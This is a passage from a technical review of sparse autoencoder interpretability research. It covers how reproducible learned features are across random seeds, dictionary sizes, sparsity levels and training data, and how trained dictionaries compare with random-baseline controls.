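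Training more dictionaries slowly reduced the share of features without a match. With nine seeds, about 35% of the features in a typical Pythia dictionary still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. A curve that levels off above zero fitted the trend better than one that falls to zero, which suggests that some features would stay unmatched however many seeds one added.

Many unshared features were still interpretable. In Paulo and Belrose's automated interpretation, Llama 3.1 70B used each feature's label to identify the texts on which the feature fires. The average score was 0.72, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Features that recurred in more seeds scored higher on average, but a sizeable share of those found in only one dictionary also scored well. One of them fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases and scored 0.865. Its assigned partner in the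 other dictionary had a cosine similarity of 0.10 and a vague label about characters inside longer words. This pair is an extreme case, since the team selected it for having one good label and one poor one, but it shows that a single training run can miss a feature that people would find meaningful.

### Stable and unstable features

Estimating how often a feature reappears across random seeds takes more than two dictionaries. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 features each on layer 7 of GPT-2's residual stream. They estimated each feature's reappearance probability as the fraction of the other 95 dictionaries that contained a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the feature's own. They called a feature stable if its reappearance probability was at least 95% and unstable if it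 was at most 5%.

The average probability was about 75%, and most features lay near one end of the scale or the other. Across the paper's runs, 45% to 52% of features were stable and 8% to 10% were unstable. The rule was looser than the one that gave 42% shared, since it ignored encoder directions, and the dictionaries were half as wide, which may explain why these results look much better. Instability was higher in some other settings. In layer 7 of Pythia-160M, the unstable fraction rose from 6% with 16,384 features to 47% with 65,536. In layer 4 of GPT-2, it fell from 22% to 9% over the same range, so wider dictionaries are not always less stable.

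The type of SAE made a large difference. Earlier studies had found that over 90% of features recurred between seeds on GPT-2, but they used smaller ReLU dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose confirmed that ReLU SAEs overlap more than TopK ones, even at similar sparsity. Gerasimov and colleagues compared five types on GPT-2 at similar L0. (HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several values of k.)

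| SAE type | L0 | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.3% | 9.7% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The most reproducible dictionaries reconstructed the activations worst. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) reports the same trade-off on Pythia-160M, with a smaller gap. At an L0 of about 32, ReLU dictionaries scored 0.82 for consistency between seeds and explained 84% of the variance, while TopK dictionaries scored 0.78 and explained 90%. Matryoshka dictionaries scored 0.67 for consistency. The ReLU dictionaries also contained about 247 duplicated features, and best-match counting can count every copy as a successful match.

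Gerasimov and colleagues then tested whether the unstable features matter. They switched off either a number of stable features or four times as many unstable ones, and measured the damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's next-token predictions. Switching off the stable features did far more damage to both. The factor of four was meant to offset the lower firing rate of unstable features, which fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. It more than offset the difference, since the unstable group lost about 1.6 times as many activations. However, the test did not correct for activation strength, and stable features more often had very large activations.

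The labels of stable and unstable features also differed. Among features with good labels, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of labels for unstable features and 11% for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% for unstable features and 32% for stable ones. A typical unstable feature fired on words beginning with "Tro", and a typical stable one fired on reflexive pronouns. The "coff" feature from Llama Scope resembles the unstable kind, but it is unknown whether it recurs.

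### Different directions in the same space

A new dictionary can lack a feature from an earlier one and still represent the same information. Suppose one SAE covers a plane with three directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another uses directions at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Either set can rebuild any point in the plane from positive amounts of at most two directions. But no direction in one set has a cosine similarity above 0.5 with any direction in the other, so the matching test counts no shared features.

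Gerasimov and colleagues found signs in GPT-2 that unstable features from different seeds lie in a similar space. They computed the main axes of the space spanned by one seed's unstable features, and these axes described another seed's unstable features almost as well as they described the first seed's. But by the paper's measure of effective dimension, unstable features still spread over 59% to 65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for equally large sets of stable features.

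The team also built artificial data with 100 true features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in general directions and twenty lay in a single plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered the eighty almost perfectly, while the features in the plane reappeared with a probability of only about 25%. This shows that crowding features into a small space is enough to cause instability, though the paper acknowledges that crowding may not explain all the instability in real models.

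If stable features account for most of a dictionary's reconstruction, one could build a dictionary from them. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 most likely to recur and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary dictionary and had far fewer unstable features. Its average label score rose from 0.82 to 0.85, but it did slightly worse on two tests that switch off features tied to a concept. Some features also drifted towards less reproducible directions during the extra training, so those directions probably help somewhat with reconstruction.

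### Reconstruction settles before the features do

Some features may be unshared because training stopped too early. Paulo and Belrose found that longer training increased overlap. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this from 10 million to 10 billion tokens and found that the unstable fraction fell quickly at first, then levelled off at about 8%.

A training run can look finished while dictionaries from different seeds are still becoming more similar. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained SAEs on a small transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113. Reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the data), but the mean maximum cosine similarity between seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs. It approached 0.73, 2.44 times the value for random dictionaries.

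The comparison with random dictionaries is needed because chance similarity depends on the number of dimensions. Liu's figures imply a chance value of 0.30 in the small model's 128 dimensions. In Pythia-410M, which has 1,024 dimensions, Liu found similarities of 4.3 to 4.7 times chance. This multiple is higher than the small model's, but chance is only about 0.11 for a dictionary of several thousand features in 1,024 dimensions, so the similarity would be roughly 0.5.

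Liu also found that when the training procedure reset dead features, similarity between seeds jumped to 0.888 at epoch 10 but later fell below the level reached without resets. Stopping at epoch 10 would have made the dictionary seem unusually reproducible.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, varied the amount of data and kept the number of training steps fixed. They trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google, and used the same strict rule as Paulo and Belrose to compare each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens.

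| Training tokens | BatchTopK: same partner | BatchTopK: shared | ReLU: same partner | ReLU: shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% | 85.3% | 47.3% |

"Same partner" means that the encoder and decoder matchings agreed, even if the similarity was weak. Reconstruction was close to the reference at 5 million tokens and closer at 25 million, when most features were not yet shared between seeds. A good reconstruction score is therefore poor evidence that the features are shared.

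This experiment varied the amount of training data, not the seed. The table has no figure for two SAEs that both saw 500 million tokens, so it doesn't show how closely dictionaries match when the amount of data is equal. The runs may also have started from the same random weights. Ghosh and colleagues print three example pairs, and in two of them the feature has the same index number in both dictionaries (2782 and 1507). With thousands of features in each dictionary, this would be very unlikely if the starting weights had differed. Shared starting weights could explain why so many weakly similar features were matched to the same partner, and dictionaries trained from independent seeds would probably agree less.

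Other results may also depend on a shared seed. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. Paulo and Belrose suspect that the shared seed helped another group match features between neighbouring layers.

Most of the seed experiments change as little as possible between runs. Paulo and Belrose kept the data and its order fixed, as did Gerasimov and colleagues and *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies Pythia models with three seeds per setting. Two teams working separately would also use different text and code, so their dictionaries would probably share fewer features than the ones in these experiments.

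### A theory in which common features recur

Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way of cutting up the activations and not a complete list of what the model uses. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, are more optimistic. They assume that a model builds each representation from a fixed stock of M true features, which they call atoms:

f(x) = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_M a_M

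Here aᵢ is the direction of an atom and zᵢ is its strength in the text x. At most K atoms are active (zᵢ > 0) in any text. They proved that this description is essentially unique if the texts use the atoms in enough different combinations. Any smaller dictionary that still described every text exactly would need at least twice as many active atoms for some texts.

Real dictionaries are too small to hold every atom. The main theorem, which Peng and colleagues call the recovery principle, covers this case. Let pᵢ be the fraction of texts that contain atom i, and let T(m) be the sum of these fractions for all atoms except the m most common. A near-optimal dictionary with m features is guaranteed to recover atom i if

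pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

where C is a constant that does not depend on m. A larger dictionary leaves out fewer atoms, which lowers T(m) and brings rarer atoms within the guarantee. The guarantee is weak, however. If an atom's frequency falls with the square of its rank, a dictionary 100 times larger is certain to recover only about ten times as many atoms. In simulations SAEs recovered many more than that.

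The theory predicts that features in a small dictionary will reappear in larger ones, and that dictionaries trained on different data will share the features common in both datasets. Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the features in 4,096-feature dictionaries had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 features. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their features. The median for principal component analysis was 1%, so similarity between the collections is unlikely to explain the whole result.

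### Whether the findings conflict

Peng and colleagues also trained second versions of three dictionaries on Google's Gemini embedding model, using new seeds. Their results look much like those of Paulo and Belrose.

| Features in the dictionary | Matched in a second seed | Matched in every larger dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 470 (91.8%) | 303 (59.2%) |
| 4,096 | 3,564 (87.0%) | 2,974 (72.6%) |
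| 32,768 | 17,856 (54.5%) | 15,881 (48.5%) |

At 32,768 features, the two teams found that 54.5% and 42% of features were shared between seeds, and in both studies the share fell as dictionaries grew. The matching rule could explain part of the remaining gap. Peng and colleagues compared only decoder directions and chose the one-to-one pairing with the most pairs above 0.7. In the example with features a, b and c, that rule also gives 2 of 3. They checked some results with a stricter rule, which counts a pair only if neither feature has another candidate above the threshold. Under that rule the example gives 1 of 3, because b and c both match the same feature. For dictionaries trained on different data, the stricter rule changed the range only from 26–59% to 25–57%, so ambiguous partners do not explain the agreement there.

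The measurements are therefore compatible, and the teams emphasise different sides of them. Paulo and Belrose stress that the shared percentage falls with size. Peng and colleagues stress that dictionaries keep gaining shared features, and the number in the table does rise from 470 to 17,856. (The percentages in the last column are not comparable with each other, because the smallest dictionary had to match eight larger ones and the largest only two.)

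The papers disagree about the features that fail to match. Peng and colleagues consider them rare atoms, or mixtures of atoms that a larger dictionary with a suitable sparsity setting would separate. Frequency data give this theory some support. In dictionaries of 16,384 to 65,536 features, a persistent feature was more common than a non-persistent one in 80% to 92% of random pairs, and Gerasimov and colleagues likewise found that unstable features fire less often. But Paulo and Belrose also found many unmatched features that fire more often than features present in every dictionary, which fits the theory less well. The theory could still hold if these features are mixtures, but someone would have to show that they separate in larger dictionaries. The seed comparison stops at 32,768 features, so it cannot show whether they do.

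The theory also assumes that atoms point in well-separated directions. Twenty features in one plane break that assumption, because any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the kind of feature that Gerasimov and colleagues found unstable in their artificial data. Both accounts could be right if stable features behave like atoms and the rest lie in crowded regions where no single set of directions is correct.

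No one has yet tested the theory on residual stream activations, which most SAE research uses. These activations carry information about each token's spelling and position that an embedding of a whole text may drop. Peng and colleagues suggest the residual stream as the natural next test.

### When one named feature does not come back

If a researcher cannot find a feature labelled "coffee" in a dictionary trained with another seed, that one failed match is weak evidence about how often the feature recurs. A feature that appears in 75% of runs has a 25% chance of being missing from any new run. Even five failures in a row are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a feature that appears in up to 45% of runs. The overall percentage for the dictionary is also not enough to determine how often this feature recurs, because features differ so much in how reliably they recur.

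If a coffee feature has no match in a dictionary trained with a different seed, the original results still hold for that direction in that model: it fired on texts about coffee, and clamping it made the model write about coffee. The new dictionary may contain a similar direction, with a cosine similarity of, say, 0.65, or it may divide the same information among several features. Researchers can look for new features that fire on the same texts, or test whether a combination of new features changes the output in the same way.

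An equally good dictionary had no "coffee" feature, which weakens the claim that "coffee" is a basic unit of the model's computation. If the feature repeatedly failed to appear with other seeds, that claim would be hard to defend. Finding it with many seeds would support the claim, and *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* recommends stability as a filter for this reason. Passing the filter would not prove the claim, though, because a filter based only on encoder directions could let through features like Nanda's idle ones, which had nearly the same average encoder direction in both seeds.

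Seed dependence most weakens claims that a feature is absent. If a safety team searches one dictionary for a deception feature and finds none, the model may still represent deception, because a dictionary trained with another seed might have contained the feature. In the Pythia experiment, about a third of a dictionary's features appeared in none of the other eight dictionaries, and some of those features had clear meanings.

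## Dictionary size, sparsity and training data

Replicators seldom change only the random seed. They may also train a larger dictionary, aim for a different L0 or use different text, and each change affects which features they find.

### Larger dictionaries split features

The original argument for large dictionaries was that language models represent many concepts. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (*Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, 2025) trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4, and their quality measures generally improved with dictionary size.

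Increasing dictionary size also causes feature splitting. For example, Anthropic's single San Francisco feature split into eleven narrower ones. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a simple case in Gemma Scope, where one dictionary has separate features for tokens that begin with a lower-case "l" and a capital "L". This does little harm, because a reader can find and combine both features.

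Feature absorption is harder to notice. In another Gemma Scope dictionary, feature 6510 fires on most tokens beginning with S but not on "short", where feature 1085 fires instead. To locate the spelling information, Chanin and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that finds the direction for "starts with S" in the activations. Feature 1085 has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with that direction, about a fifth of the value for feature 6510, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount along it. Switching off feature 1085 hurt the model's ability to name the first letter of "short" far more than switching off any other feature. After the team removed the probe's direction from feature 1085, switching it off had little effect.

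The sparsity penalty favors this arrangement. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are represented by perpendicular unit vectors p and s, and the activation for the word "short" is p + s. With a separate feature for each, both fire at 1 and the L1 penalty is 2. A single feature with direction (p + s)/√2 reconstructs the activation equally well by firing at 1.41, which lowers the penalty to 1.41. The general "starts with S" feature then doesn't need to fire on "short" and can still fire on other words that start with S. In simulations, absorption appeared when one true feature fired only in the presence of another, but not when all features fired independently.

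Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in wider and sparser dictionaries. Their count is conservative because it includes only cases where the general feature does not activate at all and one other feature dominates. They measured absorption only for first-letter spelling, so the rate for concepts such as deception is unknown.

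The matching methods used in seed studies can miss absorption. In the simulation, the general feature kept the correct decoder direction, and only its encoder learned the exception. Two dictionaries could therefore each have a "starts with S" feature with the same decoder direction that does not activate on different words in each dictionary.

### Whether any size gives the right units

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* whether some dictionary size yields the model's basic units. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones).

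A test of completeness added features one at a time from a larger GPT-2 dictionary to a smaller one. A feature that lowered the reconstruction error carried information the smaller dictionary lacked, while one that raised it duplicated information already there. Features with a cosine similarity below 0.7 to everything in the smaller dictionary tended to lower the error. Of 1,536 features in one dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart among the 768 in another. One of these fired on "make sure", and its nearest neighbours had a similarity of about 0.3. The remaining 879 outnumber the smaller dictionary's features, so some must share a counterpart, as feature splitting would predict.

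To test whether features could be split into smaller parts, the team trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of a 49,152-feature dictionary. The second SAE had 2,304 features and rebuilt each direction from about four of them. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into parts that included science, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

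Leask and colleagues again blame the sparsity penalty. If a model represents three colours and three shapes, a small dictionary can use six features and activate two for a blue square. A larger one can use nine features, one for each combination, and activate only one. This fits poorly with the theory of Peng and colleagues, who expected larger dictionaries to separate mixtures of true features, though they also required a suitable sparsity setting.

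The Einstein result is weaker evidence than it looks because the second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, and the unexplained part could include something specific to Einstein. A model could also have a separate variable for Einstein that lies near those for other scientists. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist and advise trying several dictionary sizes for each task.

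How many of the original features a replication recovers depends heavily on whether its dictionary is larger or smaller than the original. *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching*, a study posted on the forum LessWrong, examined 73 SAEs and compared GPT-2 dictionaries of 3,072 and 12,288 features. Depending on the training text, 78% to 89% of the smaller dictionary's features had a match in the larger one, but only 22% to 26% of the larger one's features had a match in the smaller. One-to-one matching would have limited the second figure to 25%, because the larger dictionary has four times as many features.

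### When L0 is too low

In *Sparse but Wrong*, David Chanin and Adrià Garriga-Alonso argue that L0 has a correct value, the average number of true features active at once, and that a dictionary with a lower L0 learns wrong directions. Researchers usually treat the choice of L0 as a tradeoff between reconstruction quality and sparsity.

Their proof includes an example with two perpendicular, unit-length true features, f₁ and f₂. In 40% of cases f₁ occurs alone, in 40% both occur, and in the remaining 20% neither does. On average 1.2 true features are active, but the SAE can use only one of its own features at a time. The table compares two possible directions for the SAE feature that handles the cases containing f₁.

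| Direction of the SAE's feature | Squared error, f₁ alone | Squared error, both | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 0.6f₁ + 0.4f₂, scaled to length one | 0.308 | 0.077 | 0.154 |

The pure direction gives no error when f₁ occurs alone but misses f₂ whenever both occur. The mixed direction gives a small error in both cases, but its average error is less than half as large, so training favours it. The example fixes the SAE's other feature at f₂. If that feature could also change, it could learn the direction f₁ + f₂ and reduce the error to zero, which would be absorption.

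Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then simulated 50 true features, with 11 active on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned them all. With an L0 of 18, many of the learned features were still correct, but with an L0 of 5, every one was a mixture of true features. When both were held to an L0 of 5, the mixed dictionary had a squared error of 2.73 and the correct dictionary had 4.88. Plots of reconstruction against sparsity, a standard way to compare SAE designs, would therefore make the wrong dictionary look better.

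In smaller simulations, positively correlated features mixed positively, negatively correlated ones mixed negatively, and uncorrelated ones stayed separate. The general proof doesn't fully explain this pattern, because its formula implies positive mixing for any two features that sometimes occur together. The proof covers an SAE without constant offsets, but the simulated SAEs had them, which may account for the difference.

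### Choosing L0 for a real model

Nobody knows the true L0 of a real language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso look for signs of mixing. If many features contain a piece of the same true feature, their directions become more alike. The researchers train dictionaries at a range of L0 values and compute the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of decoder directions. The best L0 should lie near the minimum, just above the point where similarity rises sharply as L0 falls.

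For dictionaries of 32,768 features on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, that point was an L0 of around 200. On a benchmark of over 100 tasks, classifiers that used small groups of features also performed best around that L0. Most of the public dictionaries the two researchers surveyed have an L0 below 100.

The L0 of 200 is a rough guide. In one Gemma layer the similarity curve was nearly flat over a wide range, and in another the minimum was about 200 for BatchTopK dictionaries but 250 to 300 for JumpReLU ones. The best L0 also depends on dictionary size. In a simulation with only 25 SAE features for the 50 true ones, it fell from 11 to 7.6, so a replicator who changes the dictionary size cannot simply keep the published L0. The researchers recommend the method mainly for ruling out clearly wrong values.

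Chanin's earlier work on absorption points to a lower L0 for the same Gemma model. In that work, single features identified first letters best at an L0 of 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second. Features in sparser dictionaries missed more cases, and those in denser ones gave more false positives. Chanin and colleagues warned against inferring an optimal L0 from these results because they varied by letter. Still, a group of features can compensate for its members' flaws, so the peak at 200 is weaker evidence about any single feature.

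Dictionaries with a higher L0 show less absorption. Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, trained Matryoshka dictionaries, whose nested design should protect general features. On a scale where higher means less absorption, the score rose from 86 at an L0 of 20 to 97 at 160 in Pythia-160M, and from 91 to 99 in Gemma-2-2B.

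The same team reduced absorption by replacing 30% of the tokens in the training text with an ellipsis, to break up words that often occur together. At an L0 of 20, this raised the score by 2.4 points for Pythia and 3.8 for Gemma. At L0s of 80 and 160, Gemma's score fell slightly.

### Different text, different features

The forum study tested the effect of training text more directly, using best-match counting to compare 12,288-feature GPT-2 dictionaries trained on different text collections.

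| Comparison | Features matched |
|---|---|
| TinyStories and RedPajama | 6% |
| TinyStories and the Pile | 11% |
| TinyStories and OpenWebText | 15% |
| OpenWebText and RedPajama | 24% |
| The Pile and RedPajama | 29% |
| Same text, different seed | 55–56% |

*SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* concludes that the data matter more than the seed. The comparisons with TinyStories, a set of simple synthetic stories, are the least surprising, because an SAE cannot learn a feature for legal citations from text that contains none. The 29% for the Pile and RedPajama is more informative, since both are broad collections. They may still contain concepts in different proportions, and Templeton and colleagues found that a concept's frequency strongly affects whether it gets its own feature.

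The evidence comes from one layer of one small model. In Peng and colleagues' embedding models, dictionaries trained on different collections agreed more than these did, but generally less than dictionaries trained with different seeds. That also suggests the data matter more than the seed, although the two comparisons don't come from matched experiments.

Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, asked whether the choice of training text affects how well SAEs trained from two seeds agree. They suspected that SAEs become unstable when the text is unfamiliar to the language model, so they had each model generate the text used to train its SAEs. They compared this text with instruction datasets, which contain tasks and answers, on two Pythia models that had no instruction training.

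| Training text | Shared between seeds, Pythia-1.4B | Shared between seeds, Pythia-2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Generated by the model itself | 71.5% | 29.1% |
| Alpaca | 71.4% | 22.3% |
| Open-Instruct | 71.3% | 22.1% |
| FLAN | 61.1% | 12.8% |

Only FLAN gave clearly worse results in both models. On five other models, the team compared self-generated text with the Pile and FineWeb, and the choice of dataset changed the overlap by at most about four percentage points. Self-generated text usually gave the lowest overlap. The overlap varied far more between models, from about 57% for Llama 3.2 1B to 10% for Llama 3.1 8B. Model size may not be the cause, because layer, learning rate and L0 also varied, and most of the dictionaries were trained on only 100 million tokens.

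These results don't contradict the forum study, because two collections can each give the same level of agreement between seeds and still produce different features. Both studies come from University College London and use the same two seeds, 42 and 49, so they may not be fully independent.

The choice of tokens within a single collection also affects results. Ghosh and colleagues compared random sampling with picking activations far apart from one another. With 5 million tokens from Gemma-2-2B, the spread-out sample had activation vectors 29% longer on average than the full stream. Dictionaries trained on such samples reconstructed activations less well but got better automated interpretation scores in 79% of comparisons. A replicator who samples differently could therefore report more interpretable features without a better SAE design.

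### What a paper has to report

A paper that names a feature should give enough detail for someone else to train a dictionary in which it is likely to reappear. These results suggest the following minimum:

- The number of features, how many are dead, and whether the named feature also appears at a smaller and a larger size.
- The SAE type, the L0 measured after training, and how the researchers chose it. If L0 changed during training, the schedule matters too. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's simulations, SAEs that started with too high an L0 recovered when it came down, but those that started too low kept many wrong features.
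- The exact text collection and the number of tokens. Gao and colleagues found that the tokens needed for GPT-2 grow roughly with the number of features to the power 0.6, so a dictionary 16 times larger needs about five times as many.
- The rules for selecting and preparing activations. Gao and colleagues used passages of 64 tokens and scaled every activation to length one. Ghosh and colleagues used passages of 1,024 or 2,048 tokens, dropped the marker at the start of each text and discarded unusually large activations.
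- The model version, layer, learning rate and seeds.

The paper should also include the feature's encoder and decoder directions, and examples that fit its label but don't activate it, such as "short" for feature 6510. A replicator could then check whether a matching feature also fails to activate on those examples, and look for the features that activate instead.

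## Comparing dictionaries with random controls and plain neurons

A replicator can match all these settings and find interpretable features again without learning whether training the SAE contributed to the result. If random directions get equally good labels, the labels are no evidence that the SAE found the language model's own features. In 2023, Cunningham and colleagues found that their features were more interpretable than random directions. Later controls are harder to beat, because researchers randomize one part of the SAE or the language model and train the rest as usual.

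### Recovering known features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first trained SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew. They built each data point from about 20 of 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. The SAEs had 3,200 features and a target L0 of 20, so their dictionary size and sparsity matched the data.

When all the true features were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. The BatchTopK SAE recovered 3 of the 3,200 with a cosine similarity above 0.8, and the JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs also recovered almost none. These three still explained about 67% of the variance.

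In real text some concepts are far more common than others, so the team also let feature frequencies range from about three in a million data points to six in a hundred. TopK recovered 43% of the true features and the other types recovered 7% to 9%, while explained variance was about 71%. The recovered features were almost all among the most common, which fits the theory of Peng and colleagues.

Good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that an SAE has found the right directions. It is less clear how often SAEs fail this badly on real models. Korznikov and colleagues argue that a more realistic test would only be harder, because real features are correlated. But their data may be unusually crowded, with 20 active features in 100 dimensions, or one for every five. Their dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B, at an L0 of 160, use one active feature for every 14 dimensions.

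TopK's advantage may also be limited to artificial data. It appeared again on SynthSAEBench, a synthetic benchmark with correlated features, where TopK SAEs with an L0 of 100 reached a mean maximum cosine similarity of 0.83, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK. On GPT-2, however, Gerasimov and colleagues found nearly the same share of stable features in both types.

### Dictionaries with random parts

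For real models, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three handicapped versions:

- In the frozen-decoder SAE, the feature directions keep their random starting values, and only the encoder and the offsets learn.
- In the soft-frozen SAE, each direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its starting value must stay at 0.8 or above.
- In the frozen-encoder SAE, random encoder directions determine what each feature responds to, and training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

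The team trained these dictionaries on 500 million tokens, with 73,728 features for Gemma-2-2B and 131,072 for Llama 3 8B. To score interpretability, GPT-4o-mini labelled 200 features, then tried to use each label to pick out the texts on which the feature fires. The probing test measures how well the single best feature for a concept, such as sentiment or programming language, predicts whether that concept is present.

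The editing test replaces some of the feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", using a trained mask to choose which ones. After a good edit, the model outputs Japan as the country Paris is in but still outputs French as the language spoken there. The score is the average of how well the edit changes the target fact and how well it preserves the others.

According to the abstract, the random baselines match trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72). No single baseline achieved all three scores. In the full results for BatchTopK SAEs in layer 12 of Gemma, the probing score of 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder and the editing score of 0.73 from the soft-frozen one.

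| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The frozen decoder's editing score overstates its performance. An edit that does nothing should score about 0.5, because it preserves every other fact but changes no target. One failed run supports this: a frozen-decoder SAE on Llama explained none of the variance and performed at chance on probing, yet its editing score was 0.49. The trained SAE scored about 0.23 above this baseline, and the frozen decoder about 0.06 above it. In layer 19 of Gemma and in Llama, even the trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so the near-ties there are not very informative.

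### How much a soft-frozen direction can learn

The editing result therefore depends on the soft-frozen SAE, as does the interpretability score of 0.88 that the paper's main text gives for a BatchTopK baseline. Korznikov and colleagues argue that this SAE cannot represent the model's features. They calculate a chance of less than one in 10³¹⁵ that a given feature lies within reach of any of the 73,728 starting directions.

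The calculation asks whether a direction can reach the true feature exactly, and it doesn't need to. Let r be the random starting direction and t a true feature perpendicular to it, both of length one. Training can move the SAE's direction to

d = 0.8r + 0.6t

This also has length one, and its cosine similarity with r is 0.8, so the rule allows it. Its cosine similarity with t is 0.6, while that of the closest of 73,728 random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would be about 0.09.

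The sum of several such features can point closer to t than any one of them does. If four of them start from perpendicular directions, all lean towards t and fire equally, their sum is 2.4t plus a random part of length 1.6. The sum's cosine similarity with t is 0.83.

The team also tried stricter limits. At a limit of 0.95, a direction can still reach a cosine similarity of 0.31 with a perpendicular target. The SAE then explained 69% of the variance and scored 0.68 for editing, compared with 43% and 0.56 for uniformly random directions that could not move at all. This large gap suggests that the soft-frozen SAE learns useful directions even with little freedom to move, which makes it a handicapped SAE rather than a random one.

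Korznikov and colleagues suspect that the directions in ordinary SAEs also barely move during training. After 5% of its training, one JumpReLU SAE had an explained variance of 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end, and most of its directions were still near their starting points. But Liu had found that features keep changing long after reconstruction levels off, so a measurement that early does not show where the directions end up.

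The fully frozen SAEs support a narrower conclusion. With a frozen decoder, probing with one feature was nearly as accurate as with a trained SAE. The gap was wider with five features, and in layer 19 the error rate was 17% with the frozen decoder, compared with 10% for the trained SAE. Probing and interpretability scores depend only on when features fire, which the encoder determines. A frozen-decoder SAE still has a trained encoder, so the frozen encoder is a stricter control for these two tests. Its probing score was 0.64, compared with 0.50 for guessing, and about 30% of its features had interpretability scores above 0.7.

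Random features can therefore look meaningful, especially when a test picks the best of tens of thousands. But saying that the baselines match trained SAEs overstates the overall result. Even with only three seeds per setting, trained SAEs did significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons. The team presents its findings as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on SAEs, and recommends training the three baselines alongside any new design. The margin over each baseline would be more informative than the raw score.

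### Language models that have learned nothing

Those experiments used activations from trained language models, so even a random direction could pick up something the model had learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) instead randomised the language model and trained the SAEs normally. Their paper, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, first appeared as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*.

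The team used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version, they replaced each trained weight matrix with random noise of the same mean and variance. In another, they did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input. They also used the models as they were before training. As a control that should fail, they gave the trained model a new random input vector each time a token occurred.

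Llama 3.1 70B labelled 100 features from each SAE. It then received texts with some tokens marked and used the label to judge whether those tokens activated the feature. In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for trained and randomised models overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance.

A random network can produce easily labelled features because it still treats the same token in a similar way each time. Suppose the input is x = Dz, where z is a sparse code for the tokens and D holds their directions. Multiplying by random weights W gives

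Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed, but the sparse code is the same, and an SAE may be able to recover it. Real networks also have nonlinear steps, but in the team's simulations the sparse structure was still detectable after them. A feature that fires only on the word "nature" is easy to label, even if the network has learned nothing about nature.

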